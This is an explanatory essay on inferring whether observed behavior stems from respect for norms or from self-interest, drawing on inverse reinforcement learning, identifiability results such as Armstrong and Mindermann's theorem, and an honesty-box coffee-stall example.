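# Separating norm-following from self-interest in observed behavior

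## What separating norm-following from self-interest means

Separating norm-following from self-interest means working out, from what a person does, how much of the behavior comes from regard for a rule and how much from the advantages of obeying it. A commuter who buys a ticket on a line without barriers may think that passengers ought to pay, fear an inspector, or want the railway to stay in business, and an observer who sees only the purchase can't tell which. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied this problem. Machine-learning researchers took it up more recently, when they began to build systems that learn what people want by watching them.

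Scholars disagree about whether people conform mainly out of self-interest or out of respect for rules. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, report that many economists explain conformity by sufficiently strong incentives, while social theorists regard respect for rules as the most basic support of social order. Part of the disagreement is about words. Researchers who use "norm" and "self-interest" differently will classify the same behavior differently, so this section defines the terms first.

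### Demonstrators, rewards and planners

The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behavior an observer studies to learn what motivates it. A *policy* describes what the demonstrator does in every situation, including situations that have not come up yet. It can be probabilistic, as when a customer pays four times out of five. A *reward function* represents what the demonstrator wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Economists call this a utility function.

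Wanting something is different from acting on it, and some process has to connect the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the *planner*. It turns a reward function into a policy, whether rationally or not. A perfect planner always finds the best action, but people forget things, hold false beliefs and change their minds about the future as it gets closer.

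*Inverse reinforcement learning* means trying to infer a reward function from an agent's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given, such as one point for winning a game of chess, and the agent is trained to collect it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of inferring rewards to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that econometricians had independently developed closely related mathematics. In the largest published application they know of, researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

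Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for an observer to infer the reward behind a behavior instead of just copying the behavior. The learner may have to act in new surroundings, do better than the demonstrator, or have goals that people can inspect.

Any such inference needs an assumption about the planner. The most common is *noisily rational choice*, in which the demonstrator chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so chooses better options more often. With two options, the log-odds of choosing one over the other (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are then proportional to the difference in their values. Rawat and Rust explain that this formula can be interpreted in more than one way. Econometricians usually assume that a person always picks what is best for her, partly for reasons the observer cannot see,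 while some machine-learning methods assume that she makes mistakes. The interpretation matters for norms because one of those unseen reasons may be a norm.

### Three parts of a reward

The reward function has three parts. The *selfish component* comes from the demonstrator's own payoffs, including sanctions and reputation. The *norm component* comes from complying with a rule, regardless of how that affects anyone's payoff. *Concern for others* comes from other people's payoffs and is neither selfish nor norm-following. For example, a customer who pays because the seller is poor is acting out of concern for the seller rather than following a rule, so she would stop paying if the seller became rich.

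Fear of a fine and concern for one's reputation therefore count here as selfish motives, even when they lead to good conduct. Guilt is harder to place. It is more useful to restrict "payoff" to what happens to a person, such as losing money or getting a cold reception from neighbors, and to treat guilt about breaking a rule as part of the norm component. If obeying a rule to escape a bad conscience also counted as self-interest, every motive would be selfish and there would be nothing left to separate.

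Gächter and colleagues draw these lines differently, using four motives. Their "extrinsic incentives" cover sanctions and reputation, and so match most of the selfish component, while their "social preferences" match concern for others. They split what remains into intrinsic respect for rules and "social expectations", which are beliefs about what others do and approve of. They count someone as having intrinsic respect only if that person follows the rule regardless of what anyone else does or thinks.

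*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives nearly the opposite definition, in which conformity to a social norm is conditional on expectations about other people. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would still tell the truth in a world where people systematically lie. If he would stop, he has been following a social norm by her definition but lacks intrinsic respect by that of Gächter and colleagues.

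In the three-part scheme, social expectations are beliefs rather than part of the reward, but they can change its size. A woman who wants to follow a rule as long as others do has a norm component that shrinks when she learns they have stopped. If she minds their disapproval instead, the same news changes her selfish component.

Two further schemes come from research on artificial agents. *NormGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar norms, counts something as a norm when a community publicly sorts conduct into allowed and forbidden and visibly punishes what is forbidden. Sanctions are therefore part of the definition, although an agent that complied only to avoid them would count here as selfish. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides each agent's reward into an intrinsic part and a level of altruism. It has no separate term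 for norms, so any respect for a rule has to be counted as intrinsic reward or as altruism. Because definitions vary, two published estimates of how much norms matter could differ a good deal without any disagreement about the facts, so readers should check how each paper defines a norm before comparing them.

### Where a norm can sit

Even with the definitions fixed, a norm can influence a decision at several points. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) describe the rival theories in terms of reinforcement learning and ask which variable in the decision a norm alters.

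Suppose first that the norm sits in her reward, so that riding without a ticket costs her something in itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, write a reward of this kind for simulated agents. They start from the agent's own desires and subtract an expected cost of violation. For a single norm the formula reduces to

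R′ = R − P × C × v

where R is the reward from the agent's own desires, P is the probability the agent assigns to the norm's being in force, C is how much the agent minds breaking it, and v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A commuter who is half sure that the rule applies on this line, and who would mind breaking it as much as losing $4, has an expected cost of $2. So would a commuter who is certain of the rule and minds half as much. The norm component thus already mixes a belief with a feeling.

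The norm could also be a habit in her planner. She buys a ticket because she always has, without considering what she wants. Bicchieri argues that people often comply this way, when a cue in the situation calls up a default rule from memory and they follow it without deliberating. An observer who assumes a rational planner must attribute the habit to her reward, and so may mistake routine for respect for a rule. Bicchieri points out that a purely behavioral account could not distinguish shared standards of fairness from the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning.

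The norm may also be external to her, enforced by inspectors and disapproving looks. It then changes what she expects to happen if she does not pay, but not what she wants or how she decides, and it enters her reward through the selfish component. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also allow for this, since their agents may comply out of intrinsic motivation or because compliance is strategically valuable. Morris and Cushman suggest that more kinds of experience can alter beliefs about consequences than can alter rewards or habits. For example, news of an inspectors' strike could lead a commuter who pays out of fear to stop paying by the afternoon, while one who pays out of habit might go on buying tickets for months.

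### What it means to identify a motive

A quantity is *identifiable* if no two values of it predict exactly the same data. Its *identified set* contains all the values that remain compatible with unlimited data of the kind observed. A small example:

If someone discloses only that two numbers add up to 10, the sum is identifiable but the first number is not, because it could be 3, 9 or −40.

If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, hearing the sum again will not help us work out either number. For this reason, Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, puts identification before estimation. Identification concerns what one could learn from a whole population, without sampling error. An assumption can help a great deal. If neither number is negative, the identified set for the first shrinks to the range from 0 to 10. Lewbel gives an example with household budgets. Suppose an economist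 knows that households devote exactly 30% of their spending to food on average, and knows nothing else about their spending. Since shares cannot be negative and must add up to one, the average share for clothing lies between 0 and 70%, and more data on food will not narrow that range.

Motives are in the position of the two numbers. Behavior depends on their total, and the observer wants the parts.

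### The honesty box

An unattended coffee stall has a sign with the price and a box for the money beside the pot. Each customer pours a cup and either pays or leaves without paying.

The stall and its numbers are imaginary, but researchers have used real boxes of this kind. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes an early study in a university tea room, where people paid more for their tea and coffee under pictures of eyes than under pictures of flowers. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, tried to replicate the effect and failed, as several others had.

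Let the customer be noisily rational. Then

log-odds of paying = k(N + A + S − c)

The price is c. In dollars, N is what following the norm is worth to the customer, A is her concern for the seller, and S is her fear of being caught. If she would give $20 to avoid an embarrassment and has a 10% chance of suffering it, S is $2. The selfish component of paying is S − c. Her sensitivity to money is k. When k is near zero, she decides whether to pay almost at random, and when k is large, a difference of a few cents determines her choice.

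Now suppose that 80% of customers pay when the price is $1, and treat them all as alike. The odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. So k(N + A + S − 1) = 1.39, which is one equation with four unknowns. Very different customers satisfy it:

| Customer | k | N | A | S | Share paying at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 1.39 | $2.00 | $0 | $0 | 80% |
| Likes the seller | 1.39 | $0 | $2.00 | $0 | 80% |
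| Fears being caught | 1.39 | $0 | $0 | $2.00 | 80% |
| Mixed motives, watches every cent | 13.9 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.40 | 80% |
| Strong motives, barely notices money | 0.139 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 80% |

If the observer somehow knew that k was 1.39, they could identify the sum N + A + S as $2, but not N, the part due to the norm. N could be anywhere from zero to $2 if no motive is negative, and higher if the customer dislikes the seller, since dislike is a negative motive. Without k, the observer knows only that the sum exceeds $1, and N could be any amount from zero up. Data on another ten thousand cups of coffee would make the 80% more precise but would not narrow these ranges.

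The formula also makes two assumptions that simplify the observer's task. It assumes that customers are alike, but the same 80% could come from four people who always pay and one who never does. It also assumes that customers plan in a noisily rational way. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such an assumption, any reward function is compatible with the behavior.

### Why the split matters

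For some purposes, the differences between the customers in the table do not matter. If k is 1.39 and the seller wants to know how many will pay $2, the first three customers all lead to the same prediction, which is half. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions hold in this way even when the underlying reward is only partly known.

Mistaking one motive for another leads to wrong predictions when a change affects only one of them. If customers have no chance of being caught, the rule-follower still pays 80% of the time, while the fearful customer drops to 20%. A seller who removed the checks after mistaking fearful customers for rule-followers would lose most of the takings. A good fit to past behavior doesn't prevent this error. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often people choose it. The result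 fits perfectly, but it can still fail once the consequences of actions change.

Researchers often infer preferences to make such forecasts. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data alone could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what car owners want and used those estimates to predict how they would behave under other taxes. If the economists had misread the motives behind existing purchases, their predictions could have been wrong.

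A learner that takes part in a community, rather than only predicting its behavior, can make two more mistakes. It may adopt selfishness as a norm. If every customer at the stall takes the largest cup because all sizes cost the same, a newcomer could conclude that people are supposed to take the largest cup, and might even reproach someone who took a small one. The learner may also mistake a norm for a personal taste. A machine that watches people put coins in the box might conclude that these customers enjoy doing so, just as they like milk. It would then see no reason to pay when it fetched coffee for an owner who did not share that taste. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports a related criticism, that inverse reinforcement learning by itself cannot capture human ethical behavior because norms shift with the social context.

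When the agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work avoid both mistakes, they do so by looking for apparent violations of self-interest. For example, an agent that leaves ripe apples on a neighbor's land is probably following a rule. To notice the violation, the observer must already have an idea of what a self-interested agent would do. If a rule and self-interest lead to the same act, as when a driver keeps to the side of the road that everyone else uses, the observer has no violation to notice.

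## Why behavior alone cannot settle the motive

The honesty-box formula made the observer's task much easier by assuming that customers are noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption but gave their observer complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, which no real observer has. She can predict every action in every situation and would learn nothing from watching longer, but she still cannot narrow down the reward.

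### Any reward fits any behavior

Write R for a reward function, p for a planner and π for a policy, so that p(R) = π means that a demonstrator who wants R and plans by p will behave as π describes. The observer knows π and is looking for the pair (p, R). Theorem 1 of the paper is:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half of the theorem, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Then p(R) = π for every reward R. The second half is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward. An observer can therefore assume almost any theory of how people decide and still find desires that fit the behavior.

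Some of the planner-reward pairs that fit a person's behavior are *degenerate*, meaning that anyone could build them mechanically from the policy π without understanding the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples. In the first, the reward is zero everywhere and an indifferent planner simply carries out π. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both signs, so the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The same behavior therefore fits a person who wants nothing, one who wants to do exactly what she does and never errs, and one who hates everything she does but does it anyway.

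The theorem also allows for more ordinary customers at the coffee stall, such as one who puts $1 in the box for every cup and would do so in any circumstances that might arise there.

| Customer | What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | To comply, which is worth $2 to her, and to keep her $1 | Picks the better option |
| Mistaken egoist | To keep her $1 and avoid embarrassment | Picks the better option, but wrongly believes that a camera is watching |
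| Creature of habit | Anything at all | Reaches for a dollar whenever she pours coffee |
| Perverse planner | To keep her $1 | Picks the worse option |

All four pay every time, but they would want different things from a machine that fetched their coffee. The rule-follower would want it to pay. The mistaken egoist would be better off if it told her there was no camera, and the perverse planner would be better off if it kept her dollar.

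### Are the strange planners too absurd to matter?

The theorem is about what the observer could conclude from behavior if she started with no assumptions about people. Surely nobody is like the perverse planner, but the observer believed that before she watched anyone at the coffee stall, so it is not an objection to the theorem.

Ruling out the perverse planner does not settle the motive, because an ordinary false belief can also reverse the motive that explains an action. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one possible hand of Bob's would beat it. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two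 rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice's call is perfectly sensible under either. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, but only if the variable names mean what they appear to mean, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

The creature of habit isn't absurd either. She is the same as the indifferent planner, and at least one current theory holds that most people resemble her. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behavior as the completion of patterns learned from one's society, and treats rational calculation as one more learned script. On this view, preferences result from the process rather than drive it. The theory's proponents also argue that it is simpler, since a rational-choice account needs both a mechanism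 that maximizes utility and a separate utility function for every context. The theory may be wrong, but an observer who dismisses indifferent planners as silly is taking a side in an unresolved dispute about human behavior.

Even if the observer rules out all three degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they can be combined. A customer could be an indifferent planner on weekdays and a greedy one at weekends, and this hybrid would fit every payment as well as the original pairs did. The observer would have to rule out the hybrids too, along with any hybrids made from them, and to do that she would have to write down most of her own theory of human nature.

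### Would more situations help?

Watching a rational demonstrator in more situations does help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies demonstrators who choose optimally. Several rewards can make the same behavior optimal in one environment, but an observer can tell many of them apart by watching the demonstrator in other environments. The remaining differences between the candidate rewards are mostly harmless, such as the choice of units.

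Further experiments do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the policy in Theorem 1 already covers every situation, including any an experimenter might create. Suppose the stall's owner announces that there is no camera, and the customer keeps paying. She could still be selfish if she did not believe the announcement, or if she believed it but forgot it by the time she reached the box. Each new observation can force us to assume a different planner without changing the motive we attribute to her. Experiments on motives are still worth doing, but they work only if we also limit how strange the planner may be.

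*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit on passive records, such as years of someone's messages or purchases. If two possible worlds generate exactly the same records but the person would prefer a different action in each, any method that uses only the records must behave the same way in both. If it picks the right action 70% of the time in one world, it can be right at most 30% of the time in the other. Whatever the split, its error rate is at least one half in the worse world. This holds however long the archive is. Interventions, reliable statements by the person, or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can distinguish the two. But by Theorem 1, an intervention alone is not enough, because if planners are unrestricted, there is always another world that also matches the new data.

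### How costly the ignorance can be

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) to show that an observer who doesn't know what a demonstrator wants may be unable to act sensibly without that knowledge. The 2017 paper studies an agent whose reward signal may be false, such as a household robot that registers high reward for standing in the shower and cannot tell whether that reading is an error. Someone who learns about wants from behavior is in a similar position, because the behavior may be a distorted version of what would best serve the demonstrator.

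The *regret* of a policy is the value that the best possible policy would have achieved, minus the value that this one achieves. If nothing limits the true reward R, every policy π satisfies

worst regret of π over all R ≥ ½ × (worst regret of any policy over all R)

Whatever the machine does, at least one reward consistent with the evidence makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst choice available to it.

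The proof pairs each reward with its mirror image. Suppose the owner values fetching coffee and paying for it at 1 and fetching it without paying at 0, or the reverse. If the machine pays with probability q, it loses 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. These losses add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½, and the machine can achieve that minimum by tossing a coin. In general, let M be the value of the best policy under some reward, m the value of the worst, and G the value of the machine's policy. Its regret is M − G under that reward and G − m under the mirror image. These add up to M − m, the greatest possible regret, so the larger is at least half of that.

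The argument holds even when the possible rewards don't include every conceivable one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) derives a similar bound for any sufficiently rich set of rewards. In its example, an agent knows one of two places is valuable but not which one. The agent's best option is to move back and forth between them, which loses half the attainable value.

These are bounds on the worst case. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that the owner hates paying will expect to lose much less than half, but again, she did not get that estimate of likelihood from the behavior.

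### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Scientists often face a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and a scientist chooses a simple one. An observer of motives could likewise prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the observed behavior. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why this method, which works well elsewhere, seems to fail here.

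Simplicity here is measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of tosses can produce it.

The measure depends on the programming language. Anyone can design a language so that a favored explanation takes one symbol and every rival takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, which they define using a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, building the indifferent planner from a policy, and reversing the signs of a planner and its reward. A language is *c-reasonable* if using these operations to turn any compatible pair into a degenerate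 one, or into its own negative, adds at most c to the length of the program. How small c must be is a matter of judgment, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

Proposition 7 states that in such a language the three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest pair that fits the policy. Suppose the program for the simplest pair is 1,000,000 bits long. Applying its planner to its reward yields the policy. Wrapping the policy in an indifferent planner and adding a reward of zero takes only a few more instructions, perhaps 100 bits, so the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. The true pair needs at least 1,000,000, so it can be at most 100 bits simpler than the degenerate one.

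By Proposition 8, if a planner and a reward fit the policy, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and the programs for the two pairs differ in length by at most c. So the explanation that a customer wants to comply and chooses well is about as simple as the explanation that the same customer wants to cheat and chooses badly.

How much this proves depends on how much weight small differences in complexity get. A common way of favoring simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so even between explanations of "comparable complexity", a gap of only 10 bits makes one about a thousand times likelier than the other. But the sensible explanation isn't necessarily the shorter one. An instruction to pick the highest number is as long as an instruction to pick the lowest, and changing the programming language can reverse a 10-bit difference. Armstrong adds,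 in a later post called *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, that when two explanations make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. The observer therefore keeps the odds set by the initial choice of language.

#### What remains a conjecture

Theorem 1, the regret bound and both propositions have proofs, but the remaining step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the "reasonable" decomposition, which matches human judgments about what people want and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so that favoring simpler decompositions would rule it out. They support this claim, Conjecture 9, with informal arguments.

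The best of these arguments concerns mistakes. A reasonable decomposition records how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted, in every situation. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking of a higher number, even one as irrelevant as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to contain all such details. The degenerate pairs contain almost none, because under two of them the person never errs, and under the third she errs as badly as possible at every step. Armstrong later argued more briefly, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that biases and preferences together contain more information than behavior does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

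Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, which suggests that these judgments contain a good deal of arbitrary detail. They note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer people's wants from their behavior and have not found one.

Critics have replied that this shows the reasonable decomposition is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behavior. Human behavior is also extremely complicated, and the shortest way to write down everything a woman would ever do may be to describe what she wants and how she thinks. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. Proposition 7 allows for this. The critics also worry that the argument proves too much. One can build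 degenerate theories in physics the same way, such as a "law" that lists every event in the history of the universe, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless to physicists.

Armstrong responds to the comparison with physics by arguing that choosing between theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference there, since either will do for predicting. The choice does matter for preferences, because someone who wants to help the customer will act differently depending on which explanation she accepts. This seems right but incomplete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and they can't learn that from a list of events.

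On balance, the critics have a point about Conjecture 9. Whether it is true depends on whether a short program could compute people's mistakes from their behavior, and nobody has found such a program or shown that none exists. But the critics have not given a reason to think that the reasonable decomposition is the simplest, and Proposition 8 holds whether or not Conjecture 9 is true.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. The measure could penalize explanations for running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs but allow the spliced pairs again.

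Simplicity is still useful in everyday cases. Suppose a customer pays for her coffee when someone is sitting at the next table and takes it for free when the room is empty. Most people would rightly prefer the explanation that she minds being seen, which is simpler than saying that she respects the rule but tends to forget it when alone. But simplicity helps them choose only after they have assumed that she plans more or less sensibly, which rules out other explanations.

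### The assumptions people share

People read one another's motives every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they could not have learned from observing behavior alone. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior *normative assumptions*. "Normative" here refers to standards of sensible wanting and planning, not specifically to social norms.

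The reply is convincing, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. A person also knows something of why she herself pays for coffee, and she assumes that other people's minds work like hers. That is another normative assumption, and probably a good one. Agreement between observers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who share a mistaken assumption will agree on the wrong motive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

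Both they and *The Specification Trap* (2025) compare the problem to David Hume's observation that no set of facts implies a conclusion about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* notes that a single choice may reflect a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence the system that is watching. The comparison with Hume seems looser than these writers suggest. Whether the customer pays out of fear is a question of fact. Her payments do not settle it, but other facts could help, such as what she believes about the camera. Hume's gap does arise when a machine has to decide which of her wants it ought to serve.

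Researchers have since proposed various normative assumptions, though seldom under that name. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted this idea, partly because it is very hard to apply and partly because explaining biases as adaptations assumes that people's goals are those of evolution. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the planner from data, but its method needs either some rewards known in advance or a near-optimal planner.

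A weak assumption about how someone chooses tends to reveal little about her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning what suits her, and assumes only that her average shortfall from the best she could do vanishes over time. In general, the observer can then work out her favorite action in each situation and nothing more. At the stall, the observer would learn that the customer prefers paying, but not by how much, let alone why. With the stronger assumption that the demonstrator is noisily rational, the observer can estimate the whole reward.

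Rawat and Rust, working from econometrics, reach much the same conclusion that nobody can recover rewards and beliefs from behavior without strong prior assumptions about them. Armstrong is a little more hopeful about how much people would have to specify. He suggests that an AI system that already understands human concepts might need only a simple reference to them.

### Dividing a reward that is already known

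Even if an observer knew the correct planner and the demonstrator's exact reward, she could not say how much of the reward comes from the norm. She is unlikely to know even this much. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the reward usually stays ambiguous even when the planner is known.

Leave concern for others aside for a moment and write the reward for taking action a in situation s as

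R(s, a) = R_self(s, a) + R_norm(s, a)

Now choose any function d(s, a) whatever. Add it to the selfish component and subtract it from the norm component:

R(s, a) = [R_self(s, a) + d(s, a)] + [R_norm(s, a) − d(s, a)]

The total is unchanged, so the planner, which works from the total, makes the same choice in every situation. With concern for others back in the sum, two such functions can be chosen freely.

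This gap is separate from the first and would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational and the observer knew it. Preferring the simplest d helps little, because the simplest choice puts the entire reward into one component and sets the other to zero, and it is equally simple whichever component gets the reward. Putting it all on the selfish side amounts to saying that whatever a person chooses must be in her interest. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) criticizes economists' habit of doing this. Such "definitional egoism" requires only that people's choices be consistent, so even a saint would count as an egoist if her choices were consistent.

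To close the gap, the observer has to restrict what each component may depend on. If the selfish component depends only on the money the customer ends up with, and the norm component only on whether she complies, then d must depend only on money and also only on compliance. If the observer has seen every combination of the two, d must be a constant. A constant doesn't change how much more the customer values complying than cheating, so the split is identifiable.

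At an honesty box, complying always costs money and cheating never does, so an observer never sees a customer comply for free or pay to cheat. Changing the price does not solve this. Suppose one customer values following the rule at $2 and minds only the money she loses by paying. Another values following it at $3 but also dislikes getting out her purse as much as losing $1. At a price of c dollars, the first gains 2 − c by paying and the second gains 3 − (c + 1), which is the same amount, so they behave alike at every price. To tell them apart, an observer needs either a further assumption, such as that the annoyance of paying is proportional to the amount, or a situation in which a customer can comply without paying.

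Researchers who use flexible statistical models face a similar difficulty. Rawat and Rust describe a method that learns separate terms for immediate reward and future prospects. When rewards depend on actions, a change in one term can cancel a change in the other. A team studying readers of serialized fiction avoided this problem by assuming that a reader who quits the story receives exactly zero from then on, which gave them a fixed reference point. The equivalent for norms would be a situation in which one component is known to be zero.

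Adding a moral term to the formula does not replace such a restriction. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) reviews models that add a moral cost or benefit to a person's material payoff. In one of them, by the economists Steven Levitt and John List, the moral cost depends on whether anyone is watching, whether the action harms others, and whether it accords with social norms or the law. The first two influences belong elsewhere in the scheme used here, because concern about being watched can be selfish and caring about harm is concern for others. Someone with no respect for rules could therefore have a large estimated moral cost in this model.

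Hashidate and Yoshihara (2023), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, show how a sharper restriction can help separate norm-following from self-interest. In their main example, a person divides $10 with a stranger. The selfish component depends only on the money she keeps. The norm enters only through the most generous option on the menu, which makes it harder for her to commit to a selfish choice. If she can either keep everything or split equally, the probability of an equal split in the model is 28.5%. Adding the option of giving everything away raises that probability to 32.2%, even though the new option competes with the equal split. The money she keeps under each of the old options has not changed, so under this restriction the selfish component cannot explain the rise.

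These percentages are calculated from the model. In an experiment with 104 people that Hashidate and Yoshihara use to motivate the model, 42% became more likely to choose some existing option when the menu grew, and 58% never did. Inferring a norm from such a rise relies on the restriction. If a person thinks that keeping the money looks worse to an onlooker when she could have given it all away, her reputation also depends on the menu, and the rise could be selfish.

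## Choosing assumptions about decision-making and self-interest

If we assume nothing about how people choose their actions, any behavior is consistent with any reward, so someone watching the coffee stall has to make assumptions about the customers before she can learn their motives. She must decide how well customers act on what they want and which of their payoffs count as selfish. If either assumption is wrong, the error usually distorts another part of her results, often in a way that looks like a norm.

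### How customers decide

The strictest assumption is that customers know all the relevant facts and always do what is best for them. Each choice gives the observer an inequality. If a customer pays, paying was worth at least as much to her as any alternative. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that no experiment based on this assumption can rule out a customer who values all outcomes equally. A more practical difficulty is that people in the same situation do different things. If a perfectly rational customer pays four times out of five, either she is exactly indifferent between paying and cheating, or something the observer missed was different on the fifth day. Under this assumption, mistakes also count as preferences. If a customer misreads the sign and puts in $2 for a $1 coffee, the observer has to conclude that she wanted to give away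 a dollar, and may well call this a norm of generosity.

A noisily rational model of choice allows for occasional mistakes. It also makes frequencies informative, since a customer who pays 99% of the time presumably has stronger reasons to pay than one who pays 80% of the time. Econometricians attribute the variation to reasons the observer can't see, while many machine-learning methods assume that people prefer to vary their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions of these two models give identical choice probabilities, so no record of choices could distinguish them.

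The assumption that errors are random still fails when people err consistently in one direction. A customer who misreads the sign every morning will again look generous. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that allows only for random error can predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

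To address this, they build particular failings into the planner and infer them together with the preferences. Their simulated agents may hold false beliefs or discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward d days away is worth, in the simplest version, 1/(1 + d) of its full value. People who discount this way change their minds as a payoff gets closer. Suppose the stall lets customers settle their bill on Friday, and one customer would feel relief on Saturday, worth $1.80 to her, at having kept the rule. On Thursday, the $1 she owes counts as 50 cents and the relief as 60 cents, so she intends to pay. On Friday, the dollar counts in full and the relief as 90 cents, so she doesn't. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude from a run of unpaid Fridays that the rule is worth less than $1 to her. An unmodeled bias can therefore lead an observer to miss a norm that someone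 holds, as well as to infer one that they don't.

Evans and colleagues tested their method on a small map with a vegetarian café and a doughnut chain. In one test, the agent ate doughnuts in two episodes out of three, yet the model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café and had given in to temptation. A model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. In another episode, an agent who foresaw her own weakness took a longer route to the café to avoid passing a doughnut shop. After seeing evidence that the agent liked the café, 120 people judged such episodes and rated temptation as the best explanation both for giving in and for the detour. An observer whose model of planning left out temptation might instead suppose that the second agent was obeying a rule against walking past doughnut shops.

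A known bias can even reveal more about an agent's rewards than rationality would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about them from its choice. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

This only works if the observer's model includes the right biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* describes a student who starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because he wrongly expected the work to take two weeks. An observer whose model includes only hyperbolic discounting may infer that he enjoys writing late at night.

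In that paper, Rohin Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated several kinds of demonstrators, including shortsighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, moving around a grid with seven rewarding squares. They trained a neural network to learn how each kind planned, assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. Because this assumption did not rule out perverse planners, they also either gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations or started it from a near-optimal planner.

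The researchers scored each method by how much of the best possible reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred reward. Averaged over all the demonstrators, none of whom were real people, the score was about 90% with the known rewards, 86% with the near-optimal start, and about 3% without either. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, the more flexible learned planners scored about 87%, while an exact model of the planner scored 98%. The researchers concluded that, for the time being, a middle way between learning the planner and assuming known biases was best.

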